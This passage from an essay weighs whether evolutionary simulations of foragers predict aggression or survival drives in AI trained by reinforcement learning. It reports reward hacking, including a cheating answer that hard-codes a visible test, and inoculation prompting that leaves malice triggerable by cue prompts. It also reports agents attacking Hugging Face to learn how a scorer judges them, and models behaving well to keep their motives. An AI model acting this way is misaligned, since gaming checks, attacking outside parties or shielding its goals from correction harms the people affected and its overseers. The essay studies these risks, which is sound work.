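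Making an agent more competent doesn't correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of the world and another of what is rewarding. If the model of what is rewarding is wrong, improving the model of the world only makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

### How closely AI training resembles a foraging world

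Heylighen, a systems theorist who denies that AI has drives of its own, accepts that reinforcement learning is a kind of trial-and-error selection, because it strengthens responses that succeed and weakens those that fail. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning selects for usefulness to people. The table compares a world like that of Bejjani and colleagues with the kind of reinforcement learning Eshuijs and colleagues used.

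| | Foragers | A language model in training |
|---|---|---|
| What carries forward | Copies of the weights of agents that reproduce | One set of weights, which the algorithm keeps adjusting |
| What gets a score | Nothing, since agents live or die without one | Each answer |
| What follows failure | Death | A small change to the weights |
| Where it starts | Random weights | A network that has learned from human text |

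The difference in the consequences of failure matters most for aggression. A forager that kills its neighbour eats the remains and has one fewer competitor. The model's five answers compete only in that the algorithm strengthens the better ones, and no answer can improve its chances by damaging another. This kind of training puts no direct pressure on a model to harm rivals unless the task itself contains rivals. A bad answer also does not end the model's existence, since the same network goes on to the next prompt with slightly different weights.

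People at AI companies choose which models to retire and which to build on, so Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to breeding.

During training, patterns of thought within a model compete to persist, but the model as a whole does not. Redwood Research's general principle is that training can be expected to leave an AI system with patterns of thought that cause behaviour that gets those patterns selected. A desire to please users could persist in this way without the model caring whether it survives. A model that understood its own training might also behave well to keep its present motives, which a simulated forager on a grid could not do.

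Training on human text, or *pretraining*, makes it even harder to trace a disposition to an environment. The behaviour of a forager that starts with random weights comes from the world it evolved in and from chance, whereas a language model has already learned from descriptions of greed, revenge, generosity and fair play before its reinforcement learning begins. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the model's survival-oriented behaviour to this text. Heylighen thinks the model also acquires human ethical values from it, but he hasn't tested this by varying the text either.

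*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluated language models in small grid worlds designed to test safety. Without any training on the task, leading models scored well on the reward they could observe but badly on a hidden safety objective. The behaviour was present from the start, so selection in those worlds can't have caused it, and further reinforcement learning didn't correct it.

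### The same reward under a different description

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a study of *reward hacking* in reinforcement-learning environments from real production training. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, reward hacking in these environments led to misconduct well beyond the original tasks, both in safety evaluations and in realistic work as an agent. Several measures reduced this spread, including more varied safety training and *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training prompt to ask for the unwanted behaviour.

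The effect of the prompt matters most for inferring goals from environments. A hack earns the same reward whether or not the prompt describes hacking as acceptable, so if that description changes how far misconduct spreads, the reward scheme alone can't have determined the model's disposition. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that the study used a closed model and reported limited details of its training, which makes the result hard to reproduce or extend to other models.

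Two studies of open and commercial models found similar effects with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating sample answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming answers that all cheated. For example, if a problem asked for a function that doubles a number and the visible test checked that 3 gives 6, a cheating answer would always return 6. Models trained on these answers under ordinary prompts learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only the visible test, the models cheated less on ordinary requests afterwards. With two of the four such prompts they tried, the model even wrote more correct solutions than it had before training.

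*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a special prompt, the model learned both traits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

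They used the same method on models that become broadly malicious after training on something narrow, such as insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples made the models much less malicious once the instruction was removed, but they still wrote insecure code. An irrelevant instruction didn't work, and neither did one that resembled a successful prompt but didn't mention the flaw in the code.

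A forager's closest equivalent to such a description is a cue. If fighting pays off only when a light is on, a population may evolve to fight only when it sees the light, and observers who test it only in the dark will think it is peaceful. Something similar seems to happen with language models. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad malice in models that otherwise seemed free of it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes later findings that harmless prompts can have this effect if they resemble the training prompt. Inoculation can therefore make a general disposition conditional without removing it.

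The method can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a task about flattering users who were wrong, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", a difference no one could have predicted from the reward.

### Harm as a way of finding out

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. They wanted this information so that they could get a passing score. Both the attack and the search for information served an assigned task, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect of capable agents with a goal, and neither required hunger, an evolutionary history or competition with a rival.

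The incident doesn't show that the agents had a drive to attack, because nobody removed the benefit to see whether they would continue. The attack subsided after it produced nothing useful about the scoring, but many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, so this doesn't show that the others lost interest. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agents may have worked out during their runs that an attack would help, or training may have given them a general inclination to attack the scorer.

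### Why the simulations might say little about AI

Heylighen gives the most thorough argument for setting the simulations aside. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself or die. In his account, values began as ways to distinguish what helps this process from what threatens it. Natural selection added further checks, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. An AI system produces answers for people and does nothing to maintain itself. If the power failed, it would stop without trying to restore the supply. Heylighen concludes that it has acquired preferences but no inherent values, and so has no motive to dominate anyone. He expects selection for usefulness to produce flattery instead.

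This is a good reason to doubt that present training gives AI systems a forager's drives, but a weaker reason to doubt that it gives them a forager's behaviour. The players in Gathering had no bodies to maintain and could not starve, yet they learned to remove their rivals because it brought them more apples. Heylighen also grants that an AI system can form subgoals to achieve a goal set by a user, which is all that instrumental aggression requires.

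He also objects to instrumental convergence on the grounds that no physical system could calculate the consequences of its actions well enough to maximise a realistic goal. But an agent can notice that a rival is in its way without finding the best possible plan. The players in Gathering learned from repeated rewards, without making any such calculation.

### Why they might understate the risk

Other researchers think the grid worlds understate the danger. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw on decades of digital evolution experiments to warn that AI systems may soon evolve in the Darwinian sense. Their "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios correspond roughly to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI.

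Evolving AI could also change much faster than foragers that depend on small random mutations. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design. Even without those advantages, a variant that leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals goes from one in 10,000 to half the population in about 97 generations, or a little over three months at one generation a day. The researchers recommend that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

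Hendrycks thinks competition between developers could gradually weaken this control, although he says unprecedented global coordination could prevent this (*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, 2023).

Boudry takes the evolutionary danger more seriously than instrumental convergence, because natural selection has produced selfish and aggressive creatures and works regardless of what they are made of. But he argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the ecosystem scenario is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest.

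If people lost control of how AI systems reproduce, a population like that of Bejjani and colleagues would be a much closer model of AI than it is now. Even then, the survivors wouldn't necessarily be aggressive. Turchin and Burtsev's simulated worlds also produced doves and mutual defenders, depending on the food supply and on whether agents could recognise their relatives. Aggression among copies of AI systems competing for computing power might similarly depend on whether an attacker could take over its victim's computing power, how much it would risk by trying, and whether it could recognise other copies of itself.
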